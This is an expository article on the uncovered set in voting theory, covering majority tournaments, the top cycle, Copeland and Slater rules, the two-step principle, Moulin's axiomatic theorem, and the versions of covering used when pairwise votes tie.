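# The uncovered set and the welfare guarantees of majority-based voting rules

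## Majority votes between pairs, and what to do when they form a cycle

The uncovered set is a concept from voting theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. It narrows the field of candidates when majority votes between pairs of them fail to single out a winner. A candidate can be a person, a bill or any other option on which people vote. The political scientist Nicholas Miller and the mathematician Peter Fishburn introduced the uncovered set independently in 1977, and the economist Hervé Moulin (1986) worked out much of its basic theory. Researchers have since used it to limit how badly a voting rule can serve the electorate.

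### From ballots to a majority relation

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has 21 voters, who rank four candidates from best to worst:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Each majority vote compares two candidates and ignores the others. The last two groups put C above A and the first two put A above C, so C beats A by 13 votes to 8. In the other pairs, C beats B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7, B beats A by 13 to 8 and D by 21 to 0, and D beats A by 13 to 8. The majority relation is the record of who beats whom, without the vote totals.

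Under the familiar rule that the candidate with the most first places wins, A would win this election with eight, although A loses to each of the others one-on-one. C has only six first places but beats every other candidate one-on-one. Voting theorists call candidates like C Condorcet winners, after the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French philosopher who argued for electing them. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice (2024)* gives the usual reason for doing so, which is that if anyone else wins, a majority of voters prefer one particular rival to the winner and could overturn the result by acting together.

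A Condorcet winner need not exist, as Condorcet himself recognised. For example, voter 1 may rank a, b, c; voter 2 b, c, a; and voter 3 c, a, b. Voters 1 and 3 then put a over b, voters 1 and 2 put b over c, and voters 2 and 3 put c over a, so every candidate loses to another by two votes to one. The cycle arises, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent, because a different majority decides each pair. Miller (2015) points out in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that no voter belongs to all three majorities, and he therefore objects to the singular phrase "cyclical majority".

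Such cycles seem to be rare in large elections. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox (2025)* covers 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and reports no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them. A voting rule still has to produce a result for every possible set of ballots, so a guarantee about its results has to cover the sets that produce cycles too.

### Tournaments

If the number of voters is odd and everyone ranks all the candidates without ties, no pairwise vote can end in a tie. The majority relation then forms a graph with a dot for each candidate and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair. Mathematicians call this graph a tournament because it could also record the results of a contest in which every player plays every other once, with no draws. Pairwise ties complicate several definitions, so the rest of this section assumes there are none.

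Every tournament is the majority relation of some election, as McGarvey proved in 1953. *Tournament Solutions*, by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, gives his construction. For each arrow from a to b, it adds two voters. The first ranks a, then b, then the other candidates in some order. The second ranks the other candidates in the opposite order, then a, then b. These two voters cancel out on every pair except a and b, where they agree. With m candidates there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so m(m − 1) voters are enough. One extra voter, with any ranking, makes the number odd without reversing an arrow, since every pair has a margin of two. For the cycle of a, b and c, the construction gives the same three ballots as before, each twice.

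By the theorem, every tournament, however strange, can arise from some electorate, so a worst-case claim about rules based on the majority relation has to cover them all.

### The top cycle and its defects

When no candidate beats all the others, we can look instead for a group whose members each beat every candidate outside it. The smallest such group is called the top cycle. Equivalently, the top cycle consists of the candidates that can reach every other candidate through a chain of majority wins of any length, in which x beats y, y beats z, and so on.

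The two descriptions pick out the same candidates. Members of the set beat all non-members, so no chain can lead from outside the set to inside it, and only members can reach everybody. Conversely, if x can reach everybody, then anyone who beats x can too, by going through x. Therefore, nobody outside the group of candidates who reach everybody can beat anybody in it.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the top cycle is that candidate alone. Otherwise it has at least three members, and Moulin gives a proof that they can all be arranged in a single ring in which each beats the next. Several authors discovered the top cycle independently, and some writers call it the Good set or the Smith set. Moulin treats it as a minimum standard, holding that no reasonable method should choose a candidate outside it.

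The top cycle is a very weak standard. In an example from Moulin, candidates are numbered from 1 to n, and each beats everybody with a higher number, except that n beats 1. This exception puts all n candidates into the top cycle. Any candidate in the middle of the order beats n, who beats 1, who beats everyone else, so a chain of at most three wins connects any candidate to any other. With a hundred candidates, number 99 loses 98 of 99 pairwise votes and number 1 wins 98 of 99, yet both are in the top cycle.

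This matters when an assembly votes on options two at a time and drops the loser after each vote, because every member of the top cycle wins under some order of voting. A chair who favours candidate 99 can put candidates 1 to 98 to the vote first, in any order, which leaves candidate 1. Candidate 100 then enters and beats 1, and 99 enters last and beats 100. Candidate 99 wins but would have lost to any of the other 98.

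Large top cycles also occur in random tournaments. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments (2018)* studies tournaments in which each arrow has its own probability of pointing either way. As the number of candidates n grows, the top cycle almost certainly contains all of them, provided that the weaker candidate's chance of winning in each pair shrinks more slowly than 1/n. This condition is close to the weakest possible, because the result fails if those chances can be as small as a constant times 1/n. The majority preferences of real voters are not random in this way.

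The second defect concerns the ballots behind the arrows. Moulin takes the standard example from Fishburn. Voter 1 ranks a, b, c, d; voter 2 ranks d, a, b, c; voter 3 ranks c, d, a, b. The six pairwise votes come out as follows:

| Pair | Winner | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | 3 to 0 |
| a and c | a | 2 to 1 |
| a and d | d | 2 to 1 |
| b and c | b | 2 to 1 |
| b and d | d | 2 to 1 |
| c and d | c | 2 to 1 |

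Here a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, so all four candidates are in the top cycle. But all three voters rank a above b, which means that a Pareto-dominates b, and it is hard to justify electing b when everybody would be happier with a. A sequence of majority votes can still elect b. If a meets d first, d wins, then c beats d, and b beats c. *Paradoxes of voting* (Fishburn, 1974) lists this possibility first among five paradoxes, and it can happen without strategic voting or confusion.

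Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, consider this drawback of the top cycle tolerable because unanimous preferences become unlikely as the number of voters grows and most real elections have a Condorcet winner. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the top cycle is the only method based on pairwise comparisons under which voters never gain, in a certain precise sense, by misstating their rankings. This is an advantage, but it does little to help someone who must elect one person from a cycle.

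### The Copeland and Slater rules

Two older rules narrow the choice much further. The Copeland rule, from 1951, elects the candidate with the most pairwise wins. The Slater rule, from 1961, finds a ranking of all the candidates that reverses as few majority results as possible and elects the candidate at the top.

In Fishburn's example, a and d have two wins each, while b and c have one. The Copeland rule therefore leaves a tie between a and d, which has to be broken some other way, such as by lot. The Slater rule chooses d, because the ranking d, a, b, c reverses only one of the six majority results, c's win over d, and no other ranking does as well. The tournament contains two three-way cycles. In one, c beats d, d beats a and a beats c. In the other, c beats d, d beats b and b beats c. They share only c's win over d, so reversing any other single result leaves at least one cycle in place.

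Brandt and colleagues remark that a Copeland winner is a candidate who would become a Condorcet winner after the fewest reversals of majority votes, which makes the Copeland rule similar to the Slater rule. Both a and d are one reversal short, since each loses one vote. The Slater rule also requires the results among the remaining candidates to be free of cycles. Once a is on top, b, c and d still form a cycle, and breaking it takes a second reversal.

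Moulin found Slater's idea much more appealing than the other, though he noted in 1986 that little was known about the candidates it elects. It is also far harder to carry out. Counting pairwise wins is easy, but deciding whether a given candidate can be a Slater winner is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on all large cases. Brandt and colleagues report that the problem remains hard even with only 13 voters.

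### What the arrows leave out

Both rules are majority-only (also called "majoritarian" or "C1"), meaning that their results depend only on who wins each pairwise vote. In the election with 21 voters, B beat D unanimously and C beat B by one vote, but each win becomes a single arrow. Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda thought the vote totals should count. His method amounts to adding up the votes a candidate receives across all the pairwise contests, which gives B 13 + 10 + 21 = 44 and C 13 + 11 + 14 = 38, so B wins. A majority-only rule that respects Condorcet winners must elect C.

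Even vote totals would not show how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another, because rankings record only the order. The eleven voters who prefer C to B may see little difference between the two, while the ten who prefer B may regard C as a disaster. The majority relation would be the same if the eleven felt strongly and the ten barely cared. Ballots on which voters grade the candidates could reveal some of this, but a majority-only rule does not have that information.

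Suppose each candidate would impose some cost on each voter, and the ballots reveal only the order in which each voter ranks those costs. The distortion of an elected candidate is the ratio of its total cost over all voters to the lowest total cost of any candidate, in the worst case over all costs that fit the votes. The question is how high the distortion can be when a rule chooses the winner using only the winner of each pairwise majority vote.

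## Covering, the uncovered set and the two-step principle

In Fishburn's example with three voters, the top cycle contains b although every voter prefers a to b. We can't infer this unanimity from the majority relation, but we can see that a has the better record, because a beats b and also beats c, the only candidate that b beats.

In a tournament, x covers y if x beats y and every candidate that y beats. The uncovered set consists of the candidates that no other candidate covers.

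### Covering in a tournament

Moulin illustrates the definition with four candidates who all belong to the top cycle. Apart from the choice of names, only one tournament fits that description, and it is the one that Fishburn's three ballots produce:

| Candidate | Beats | Loses to | Who covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | d | nobody |
| b | c | a, d | a |
| c | d | a, b | nobody |
| d | a, b | c | nobody |

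Both a and b beat c, but neither covers it, because c beats d and d beats them both. Only d beats a, but d does not cover a, because a beats c and c beats d. Only c beats d, but c does not cover d, because d beats a and a beats c. The uncovered set therefore consists of a, c and d.

Candidates b and c each have one win and two losses, but only b drops out of the uncovered set. Its one win is over c, and a beats both b and c. Candidate c stays in because its one win is over d, the only candidate who beats a.

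The uncovered set also does much better than the top cycle in the example with a hundred numbered candidates, where each candidate beats everyone with a higher number except that 100 beats 1. Candidate 2 beats everyone from 3 upwards, so it covers candidates 3 to 99, leaving only 1, 2 and 100 uncovered. An uncovered candidate can still have a very poor overall record. Candidate 100 wins only one of its 99 contests, but it is uncovered because that win is over candidate 1, whom nobody else beats.

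The definition has several equivalent forms in a tournament. We can drop the requirement that x beat y, because if y beat x, then x would have to beat itself in order to beat everyone y beats. We can also say that x covers y if everyone who beats x also beats y and x loses to fewer candidates than y. *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation* (Miller 2006) lists eight such forms, which stop being equivalent once pairwise votes can tie.

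Covering is transitive and never forms cycles, even though majority wins can. Suppose x covers y and y covers z. Since y beats z, and x beats everyone y beats, x beats z. Anyone who loses to z also loses to y, and therefore to x, so x covers z.

Because covering is transitive, at least one candidate is always uncovered. A chain can start at any covered candidate and move repeatedly to one that covers the current candidate. It can never return to an earlier candidate, because by transitivity that candidate would then cover itself, which is impossible. Since there are finitely many candidates, the chain must stop, and it can stop only at an uncovered candidate. By transitivity, this last candidate covers the first, so every covered candidate is covered by an uncovered one.

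A Condorcet winner covers every other candidate, so it is the only uncovered one. In a three-way cycle, no candidate covers another, so all three are uncovered.

### Covering and unanimity

If every voter prefers x to y, then x covers y. Whenever y beats a candidate z, every voter who ranks y above z also ranks x above z, so x beats z too. The uncovered set therefore never contains a Pareto-dominated candidate, whereas the top cycle can.

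Felix Brandt and Christian Geist proved a result in the opposite direction in 2014. As Brandt and colleagues report it, a majority-only rule avoids Pareto-dominated candidates in every election only if it always chooses from the uncovered set. This is because whenever x covers y in a tournament, some electorate produces exactly that tournament while unanimously preferring x to y.

A variant of McGarvey's construction shows this. Because x covers y, any other candidate z beats both x and y, loses to both, or loses to x and beats y. In each case, one ranking of the three fits the results and has x above y. For each z, the construction adds two voters with this ranking of the three. One puts the remaining candidates below the three, and the other puts them above in the reverse order. The two voters cancel on every pair except those among x, y and z.

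Each result between two of the remaining candidates needs two more voters. If z beats w, one voter ranks z, w, x, y and then the other candidates. The second voter ranks those other candidates first, in reverse order, and then x, y, z, w. The two voters agree only that z is above w and x is above y. Together, all the voters produce the whole tournament, and all of them prefer x to y. A majority-only rule that elects y in this tournament therefore elects y in this electorate.

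### The two-step principle

The two-step principle describes the uncovered set without referring to the covering relation. A candidate is uncovered if and only if, for each rival, it beats either that rival or another candidate who beats that rival. Both directions have short proofs.

If x is uncovered, then for any rival y, either x beats y or x beats some z that beats y. To see why, suppose y beats x. Since y does not cover x, x beats some z that y does not beat. This z is not y, because y beats x. There are no ties, so z beats y.

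For the converse, suppose x is not uncovered, so some y covers it. Then y beats x, so x does not beat y directly. Since y also beats every alternative that x beats, none of them can serve as an intermediate step. Therefore x cannot reach y in at most two steps.

In the four-candidate example, a reaches d through c, c reaches a and b through d, and d reaches c through a. The covered candidate b needs three steps to reach a, going through c and then d.

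The two-step principle gives a path of at most two pairwise wins from an uncovered candidate to any rival, covered or not, but there need not be a path that short in the other direction. A covered candidate loses to the candidate that covers it and needs at least three wins to reach that candidate, if it can reach it at all. For voters' welfare, the relevant rival is the candidate with the lowest total cost, and the principle gives a path to that rival from any uncovered winner.

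Some statements of the principle also require paths to only some of the rivals. Electowiki's *Uncovered set*, a page on a wiki about voting methods, gives as an equivalent definition the set of candidates that reach everyone *outside* the set in at most two steps. That condition does not single out the uncovered set. In the example, the set of all four candidates meets it because nobody is outside, even though a covers b. Each member must also reach every other member of the set in at most two steps.

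The two-step principle also implies that, if there is no Condorcet winner, no uncovered candidate beats all the other uncovered ones. Suppose that x did. Since x is not a Condorcet winner, some candidates beat x, and all of these challengers would have to be covered. Some challenger y is uncovered in the tournament among the challengers alone. Then y reaches the other challengers in at most two steps, beats x, and reaches everyone else in two steps through x. So y is uncovered in the full tournament, which is a contradiction.

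Without a Condorcet winner, the uncovered set has at least three members, because in a set of two, one would beat the other. Moulin credits this result to Miller and adds that nothing more holds in general, because any tournament without a Condorcet winner can be the uncovered set of a larger one. His construction gives each candidate a double that beats its original and loses to all the other originals. The doubles' results against each other copy those of the originals. All the originals are then uncovered, and any original that beats x covers x's double.

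### Finding the set by squaring a matrix

The two-step principle leads to a simple calculation. Write the tournament as a matrix, with a 1 where the row candidate beats the column candidate, a 1 on the diagonal, and a 0 elsewhere. For the example with four candidates:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

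Multiplying this matrix by itself gives:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| d | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Each entry counts the ways to get from the row candidate to the column candidate in two moves, where a move is either a win or staying put. The 1s on the diagonal of the matrix being squared allow staying put, so the square includes direct wins as well as paths of two wins. A candidate is uncovered if its row contains no zero. Here the only zero is in row b and column a, so a covers b.

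Aleskerov and Subochev (2009), in *Matrix-Vector Representation of Various Solution Concepts*, credit the political scientist Jeffrey Banks with squaring the matrix for this purpose. Banks used the version without ones on the diagonal. Its square records only paths of exactly two wins, so direct wins have to be added afterwards.

With a hundred candidates, ordinary matrix multiplication takes a million small multiplications, which is trivial for a computer. The calculation becomes impractical only when there are too many candidates to list. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) applies the two-step principle to majority votes between whole assignments of items to people. With ten people and ten items, there are more than three million possible assignments. The paper leaves open whether a fast method exists for finding even one uncovered assignment.

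### Who proved what

The oldest result is from 1953, when H. G. Landau, studying dominance in animal societies, showed that every tournament has a member that reaches each of the others in at most two steps. Ismaili Alaoui and Mande (2025), in *Hardness of Finding Kings and Strong Kings*, describe the aim as finding a reasonable notion of the "most-dominant chicken" when the tournament is a flock's pecking order. Graph theorists now call such a member a king, and by the two-step principle, the kings of a tournament are its uncovered candidates.

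Duggan (2011), in *Uncovered Sets*, traces covering to Donald Gillies, who introduced a version in 1959 for cooperative games, in which players form coalitions and share the gains. Fishburn and Miller later defined it independently in voting theory. *Split Cycle* (2020) notes that Fishburn's definition allows ties in the pairwise votes, while Miller's applies only to tournaments.

Moulin cites a 1977 paper by Miller for both the definition and the two-step principle, while Miller's later note and Brandt and colleagues cite his 1980 paper.

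Moulin proves the two-step principle in a few lines as Lemma 4 of his 1986 paper. He takes the name from the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast, whose paper *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* circulated in 1981 and appeared in a journal in 1984. Brandt and colleagues credit them with the equivalence itself. Papers on distortion usually cite Moulin for the principle, although he did not claim it as his own. He did claim Theorem 1, another result about the uncovered set.

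### Moulin's theorem

Theorem 1 gives a reason to use the uncovered set rather than some other set of winners. It concerns methods that choose one or more winners from any field, where a field is any group of candidates who might stand together. The pairwise results between candidates stay the same as the field changes. Moulin considers four axioms:

- Neutrality: if the candidates exchange names, the winners exchange names with them. The method favours nobody in advance.
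- Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives: the winners from a field depend only on the pairwise results within that field. Results that involve absent candidates make no difference.
- Expansion: a candidate who wins in one field and also wins in another wins when the two fields combine.
- Condorcet consistency: if one candidate in the field beats all the others, the method chooses that candidate alone.

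The uncovered set satisfies all four properties, and only Expansion needs an argument. Suppose x is uncovered in two fields. Any rival in the combined field belongs to at least one of them, and x can reach that rival in at most two steps in that field. The same path exists in the combined field, so x is uncovered there too.

Conversely, any method that satisfies the four axioms must include the whole uncovered set among its winners in every field. It may also choose other candidates, as the top cycle does.

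The proof begins with fields of two. If x beats y, Condorcet consistency makes x the only winner.

A field of three candidates can form a cycle, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Renaming x as y, y as z and z as x leaves the pairwise results within the field unchanged, so by Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives the method must choose the same winners. By Neutrality, the winners must also be renamed in the same way. A set of winners that stays the same under this renaming contains either all three candidates or none. The method must choose at least one candidate, so it chooses all three.

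Suppose candidate x is uncovered in some field. For each rival that x beats, x wins in the field of just those two. For each rival y that beats x, the two-step principle implies that x beats some z that beats y. Then x, z and y form a cycle, and x is among the winners of that field of three. Together, these small fields contain every candidate, and x wins in all of them, so by repeated use of Expansion, x wins in the full field.

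In the four-candidate example, c beats d and belongs to two three-way cycles, one with d and a and one with d and b. Together these cycles include all four candidates, so any method that satisfies the axioms must choose c along with a and d. The argument does not work for b, because no three-way cycle contains both a and b.

An uncomfortable consequence of the theorem is that every method satisfying the axioms chooses every candidate when the uncovered set contains them all. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* shows that this is almost certain to happen in many large random tournaments.

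### Which axiom a narrower rule gives up

According to *The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments*, a central principle in the search for new methods is that "smaller is better". Anyone who defends a method that sometimes leaves out an uncovered candidate must reject at least one of the four axioms.

A method that drops only Condorcet consistency must still include the uncovered set if it lets the majority decide two-candidate elections, because the proof uses that axiom only for that case.

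Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives is also hard to reject outright, because few people would want results involving absent candidates to affect the outcome. A better option is to use information that Moulin's methods do not use, such as the margins of victory. *Split Cycle*, by Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit, introduces such a rule. In a three-way cycle with one win narrower than the other two, the rule ignores the narrowest win and elects the candidate who lost that vote. The unequal margins break the symmetry that forces a three-way tie in Moulin's proof. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (Brandt and Dong, 2022) shows that this rule still satisfies Neutrality and Expansion.

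One can also reject Neutrality. Brandt and Dong discuss two-stage majoritarian choice, which relies on a fixed order of the candidates, such as seniority. The rule discards every candidate who loses to someone higher in the order, then elects the survivor who beats all the others. Such a survivor always exists. With the four candidates in alphabetical order, a eliminates b and c, and c eliminates d, so a wins.

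The drawback is that a losing candidate's withdrawal can change the winner. If c drops out, d beats both remaining rivals and wins instead of a. The uncovered set prevents this because it satisfies a condition that Moulin calls Aizerman, under which no loser can become a winner because other losers have withdrawn.

Brandt and Dong also characterise the uncovered set without using Neutrality. They require a method to follow the majority when there are two candidates, to satisfy Expansion and Aizerman, and never to select a pair of joint winners if one would lose a vote between the two. The uncovered set is the smallest method that meets these conditions, so any narrower method must violate at least one of them, even if it rejects Neutrality.

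Most narrower rules violate Expansion. The Copeland and Slater rules satisfy the other three axioms but violate this one, as the example with four candidates shows. Both rules choose all three candidates in a three-way cycle, so c is among the winners when the candidates are a, c and d and when they are b, c and d. But neither rule elects c when all four candidates run. Brandt and Dong note that several well-known rules based on margins, including those of John Kemeny and Markus Schulze, also violate Expansion.

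There is a serious argument for giving it up. Brandt and colleagues use a tournament with five candidates and the following results:

| Candidate | Beats |
|---|---|
| a | b, c, e |
| b | c, d |
| c | d, e |
| d | a, e |
| e | b |

Candidate a covers e, and the other four are uncovered. But c can reach b in two steps only through e, so b would cover c if e were not running. It is reasonable to doubt that c should benefit from beating a candidate who has no claim to win.

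The minimal covering set, which the economist Bhaskar Dutta proposed in 1988, is the smallest set of candidates such that, whenever one outsider joins it, some member covers that outsider. In this tournament it consists of a, b and d, so it leaves out c. The method breaks Expansion but satisfies a related condition about whole sets of winners: it chooses the same set from each of two fields exactly when it chooses that set from the two fields combined. The uncovered set fails this condition. It contains a, b, c and d in the field of five, but only a, b and d when the field is just those four.

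The choice is therefore between consistency for individual candidates and consistency for sets of winners. The argument about c supports consistency for sets, because the path through e matters for Expansion no matter how weak e is. The minimal covering set is always a subset of the uncovered set, so its members still reach every rival in at most two steps.

### The axiom that always fails

In the last example, candidate c wins when e is running but loses when e withdraws. This violates the Chernoff axiom, named after the statistician Herman Chernoff, which requires a winner to keep winning when other candidates withdraw.

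Moulin proves that with three or more candidates, no method can satisfy the Chernoff axiom, Condorcet consistency and Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives together. In a three-candidate cycle, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. If y were a winner among the three, y would have to remain a winner after z withdrew, but x beats y. Withdrawing x rules out z in the same way, and withdrawing y rules out x, so no candidate can win.

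Any method that satisfies the axioms of Theorem 1 therefore violates the Chernoff axiom, and so do the Copeland and Slater rules. Brandt and Dong recall a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen that a method satisfies both Chernoff and Expansion exactly when one fixed preference relation determines all its choices. The winners in every field are then the candidates to whom that relation prefers nobody else present. No method that respects majority votes between pairs can work this way when the votes form a cycle.

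Expansion alone is equivalent to a weaker condition, in which the relation behind the choices may vary with the field, but a strict preference between two candidates must survive when other candidates leave. Covering has this property, because if x covers y in one field, x still covers y in any smaller field that contains both. Adding a candidate can therefore stop one candidate from covering another, as adding e stops b from covering c, but it can never make one existing candidate cover another.

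## What happens to covering when pairwise votes tie

Moulin's definitions and proofs assume that no pairwise vote ties. Ties are possible whenever the number of voters is even. They are common in a committee of four or six, but *Split Cycle* notes that the share of possible elections with a tied pair approaches zero as the number of voters increases. Peris and Subiza (1999), in *Condorcet choice correspondences for weak tournaments*, recall that Moulin called the extension of the theory to ties "a widely open question".

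Any pattern of pairwise wins and ties can occur. McGarvey's construction adds two voters for each win, and their preferences cancel out on every other pair, so any pair without its own two voters stays tied.

### Why one definition becomes several

The three voters in Condorcet's cycle rank a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. If a fourth voter ranks a, b, c, then a beats b by 3 votes to 1, b beats c by 3 to 1, and a and c tie.

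Whether a covers b depends on which definition we use. Candidate a does not beat everyone b beats, because b beats c and a only ties c. But everyone who beats a also beats b, trivially, because nobody beats a. The two conditions are equivalent in a tournament, where a candidate that does not beat c must lose to c, but they can differ when ties are allowed.

Four versions of covering are in common use. In all of them x must beat y to cover it, and each adds a further condition:

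| Version | x covers y if x beats y and | If x is uncovered and y beats x, there is a z such that |
|---|---|---|
| Gillies | everyone who beats x also beats y | x beats or ties z, and z beats y |
| Bordes | x beats everyone y beats | x beats z, and z beats or ties y |
| McKelvey | both of these hold | one of these two paths exists |
| Deep | x beats everyone y beats or ties | x beats or ties z, and z beats or ties y |

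Duggan introduced the deep version in 2011 and clarified the history of the others. The economist Georges Bordes published his version in 1983, together with the combined version now named after the political scientist Richard McKelvey, who developed it at length in 1986.

In the election with four voters, a covers b in Gillies's sense, which leaves a and c uncovered. In Bordes's sense, a does not cover b, but b covers c because b beats c and c beats nobody, so a and b are uncovered. McKelvey's version requires both conditions, so no candidate covers another and all three are uncovered. The deep set also contains all three.

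Some authors drop the requirement that x beat y. This makes no difference in a tournament, but with ties it produces further versions, including Fishburn's. *Split Cycle* shows a drawback of Fishburn's version using clones, which are candidates that every ballot ranks with no outsider between them. In its example, none of three clones wins, but when one withdraws, another becomes a winner. Gillies's version does not have this defect.

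### Two-step paths with ties

The right-hand column of the table shows how the two-step principle extends to ties. A weak majority path is a chain of candidates in which at least half the voters prefer each to the next, so every step is a win or a tie. An uncovered candidate reaches any rival it beats or ties in one step. It reaches a rival that beats it in two steps, through a third candidate, and the versions of covering differ over which of these steps may be a tie.

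The proofs follow the one for tournaments. Suppose x is uncovered and y beats x. In Gillies's version, since y does not cover x, some candidate z beats y but does not beat x, so x beats or ties z. In Bordes's version, x beats some z that y does not beat, so z beats or ties y. In McKelvey's version, at least one of the two conditions for covering fails, which gives one of the two paths above. In the deep version, x beats or ties some z that y does not beat, so z beats or ties y.

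Conversely, a candidate that y covers has no such path to y. For example, if y covers x in Gillies's sense and z beats y, then z also beats x, so x cannot beat or tie z.

In the election with four voters, c reaches b by tying a, who beats b. The tie comes before the win, so c is in Gillies's set but not in Bordes's. Candidate b reaches a by beating c, who ties a. Here the win comes first, so b is in Bordes's set but not in Gillies's.

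Aleskerov and Subochev turn these conditions into matrix tests. The matrix M has a 1 where the row candidate beats the column candidate, and the matrix U has a 1 where the row candidate beats or ties the column candidate, as well as on the diagonal. A candidate belongs to the deep set if its row in U × U contains no zero. The same test applies to U × M + U for Gillies's set, M × U + U for Bordes's, and U × M + M × U + U for McKelvey's. In their example with six candidates, Gillies's set leaves out one candidate, Bordes's leaves out a different one, and the other two sets contain all six.

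### Which version contains which

A path that meets a strict condition also meets a looser one, so McKelvey's set contains both Gillies's and Bordes's, and the deep set contains all three, as Duggan shows. The four sets are the same when there are no ties. Each kind of covering is transitive, and two candidates never cover each other, so each set has at least one member, by the same argument as in a tournament.

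One could also require wins throughout, so that for every other candidate y, x must beat y or beat someone who beats y. Duggan calls the resulting set the shallow uncovered set. It is smaller than the other four and can be empty. If there are only two candidates and they tie, the set is empty because neither beats the other. It is also empty for a cycle of four candidates in which each beats the next and the other two pairs tie.

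Neither Gillies's set nor Bordes's contains the other, and they may have no member in common. Duggan gives an example with six candidates, which Bordes had used in 1983 and Felix Brandt and Felix Fischer in 2008:

| Candidate | Beats | Ties | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | s | q, r, t | u |
| q | t | p, r, u | s |
| r | u | p, q, s | t |
| s | q, t | r | p, u |
| t | r, u | p | q, s |
| u | p, s | q | r, t |

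Only u beats p, and u also beats s, so p covers s in Gillies's sense. Similarly, q covers t and r covers u, which leaves p, q and r uncovered. In Bordes's sense, s covers q, because q beats only t and s beats both q and t. Similarly, t covers r and u covers p, which leaves s, t and u uncovered. Gillies's version favours candidates with few losses, and Bordes's favours candidates with many wins.

*Majoritarian Assignment Rules* compares the sizes of the sets in a setting where ties are frequent, votes between ways of assigning items to people. With five people and five items there are 120 assignments, and the paper checks every combination of rankings, up to symmetry. In all three older versions, the most common size of the uncovered set was two. In a sample of 1,000 cases with seven people, Bordes's set was almost indistinguishable from McKelvey's, while Gillies's was the smallest on average.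 This is partly because an unbeaten assignment, which often exists when there are few people, covers in Gillies's sense every assignment it beats.

### Reasons for preferring one version

Peris and Subiza object that under Gillies's and Bordes's versions, a candidate x that covers y does not always have a better record than y. In Gillies's sense, x can cover y while only tying a candidate y beats, as a does in the election with four voters. In Bordes's sense, x can cover y while losing to a candidate y ties. In the same election, b covers c in this sense, but b loses to a and c ties a. McKelvey's version rules out both cases because it requires x to do at least as well as y against every third candidate.

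Moulin's theorem can be extended to allow ties. McKelvey's set is the smallest that satisfies Moulin's four axioms, the Aizerman condition and two new conditions for ties. The first new condition is that if a method chooses exactly two joint winners, they must tie with each other. The second applies when the candidates divide into three groups, with ties inside each group. Every member of the top group beats the whole middle group and beats or ties the whole bottom group, and every member of the middle group beats the whole bottom group. In that case, if the middle or bottom group contains a winner, the group directly above it must contain one too.

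The four-voter election is the simplest such field, with a, b and c as the three groups. Gillies's set violates the group condition because c wins and b does not. Bordes's set violates the pair condition because its two winners are a and b, and a beats b.

Brandt and Dong separate the versions in a similar way. With ties, the conditions they use to characterise the uncovered set in a tournament lead to Gillies's set. One of these conditions forbids joint winners when one beats the other. If we replace it with the requirement that, in a field of three, anyone who beats a winner must also win, the smallest method that meets the conditions is Bordes's. Imposing both leads to McKelvey's. The deep set comes from requiring that, in a field of three, anyone who beats or ties a winner must also win.

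Another advantage of McKelvey's covering is that it always yields exactly one minimal covering set, Dutta's narrower alternative to the uncovered set. Duggan reports Brandt and Fischer's finding that Gillies's and Bordes's versions can each yield several, and that Bordes's may yield none.

Having these properties makes the set larger. In the election with four voters, no candidate beats a, yet McKelvey's version also keeps b and c. This is hard to accept for anyone who thinks the only unbeaten candidate should be the sole winner. Condorcet consistency does not require this, since a does not beat c.

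Duggan argues for the deep set using models of elections in which two parties choose platforms. When voters act strategically, parties in equilibrium may choose platforms outside McKelvey's set, but never outside the deep set.

### Candidates whom everyone ranks below a rival

A candidate is Pareto optimal if there is no rival whom every voter prefers. Every uncovered candidate in a tournament is Pareto optimal, and so is every member of McKelvey's set when pairs tie.

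If every voter prefers x to y, then x gets at least as many votes as y against any third candidate. So x beats every candidate that y beats, and every candidate that beats x also beats y. Since x also beats y, x covers y in McKelvey's sense, so y is outside McKelvey's uncovered set. Gillies's and Bordes's uncovered sets lie inside McKelvey's, so they exclude y too.

The argument does not work for the deep set, because a candidate that y ties may tie x as well. Duggan gives an example with four voters, but any even number will do. Half of them rank X, W, Y, and the other half rank Y, X, W:

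| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| X and W | X wins unanimously |
| W and Y | tie |
| Y and X | tie |

Everyone prefers X to W, but W ties Y and Y ties X, so W reaches X by a weak majority path of two steps and is in the deep set. W is not in Gillies's set, because no alternative beats X and X therefore covers W. It is not in Bordes's or McKelvey's set either, because W beats no alternative and X therefore beats every alternative that W beats.

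McKelvey's set is the largest that keeps the guarantee. Brandt and Geist, with Paul Harrenstein, extended their theorem on tournaments to allow ties. They proved that a majority-only rule avoids Pareto-dominated candidates in every election only if it always chooses from McKelvey's set. This holds because whenever x covers y in McKelvey's sense, some electorate produces the same wins and ties while every voter prefers x to y.

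The construction for tournaments carries over with one change. For each other candidate z, it added two voters with the same ranking of x, y and z. If z ties x or y, the two voters need different rankings:

| Results of z | One voter ranks | The other ranks |
|---|---|---|
| loses to x, ties y | x, y, z | x, z, y |
| ties x, beats y | x, z, y | z, x, y |
| ties both | x, y, z | z, x, y |

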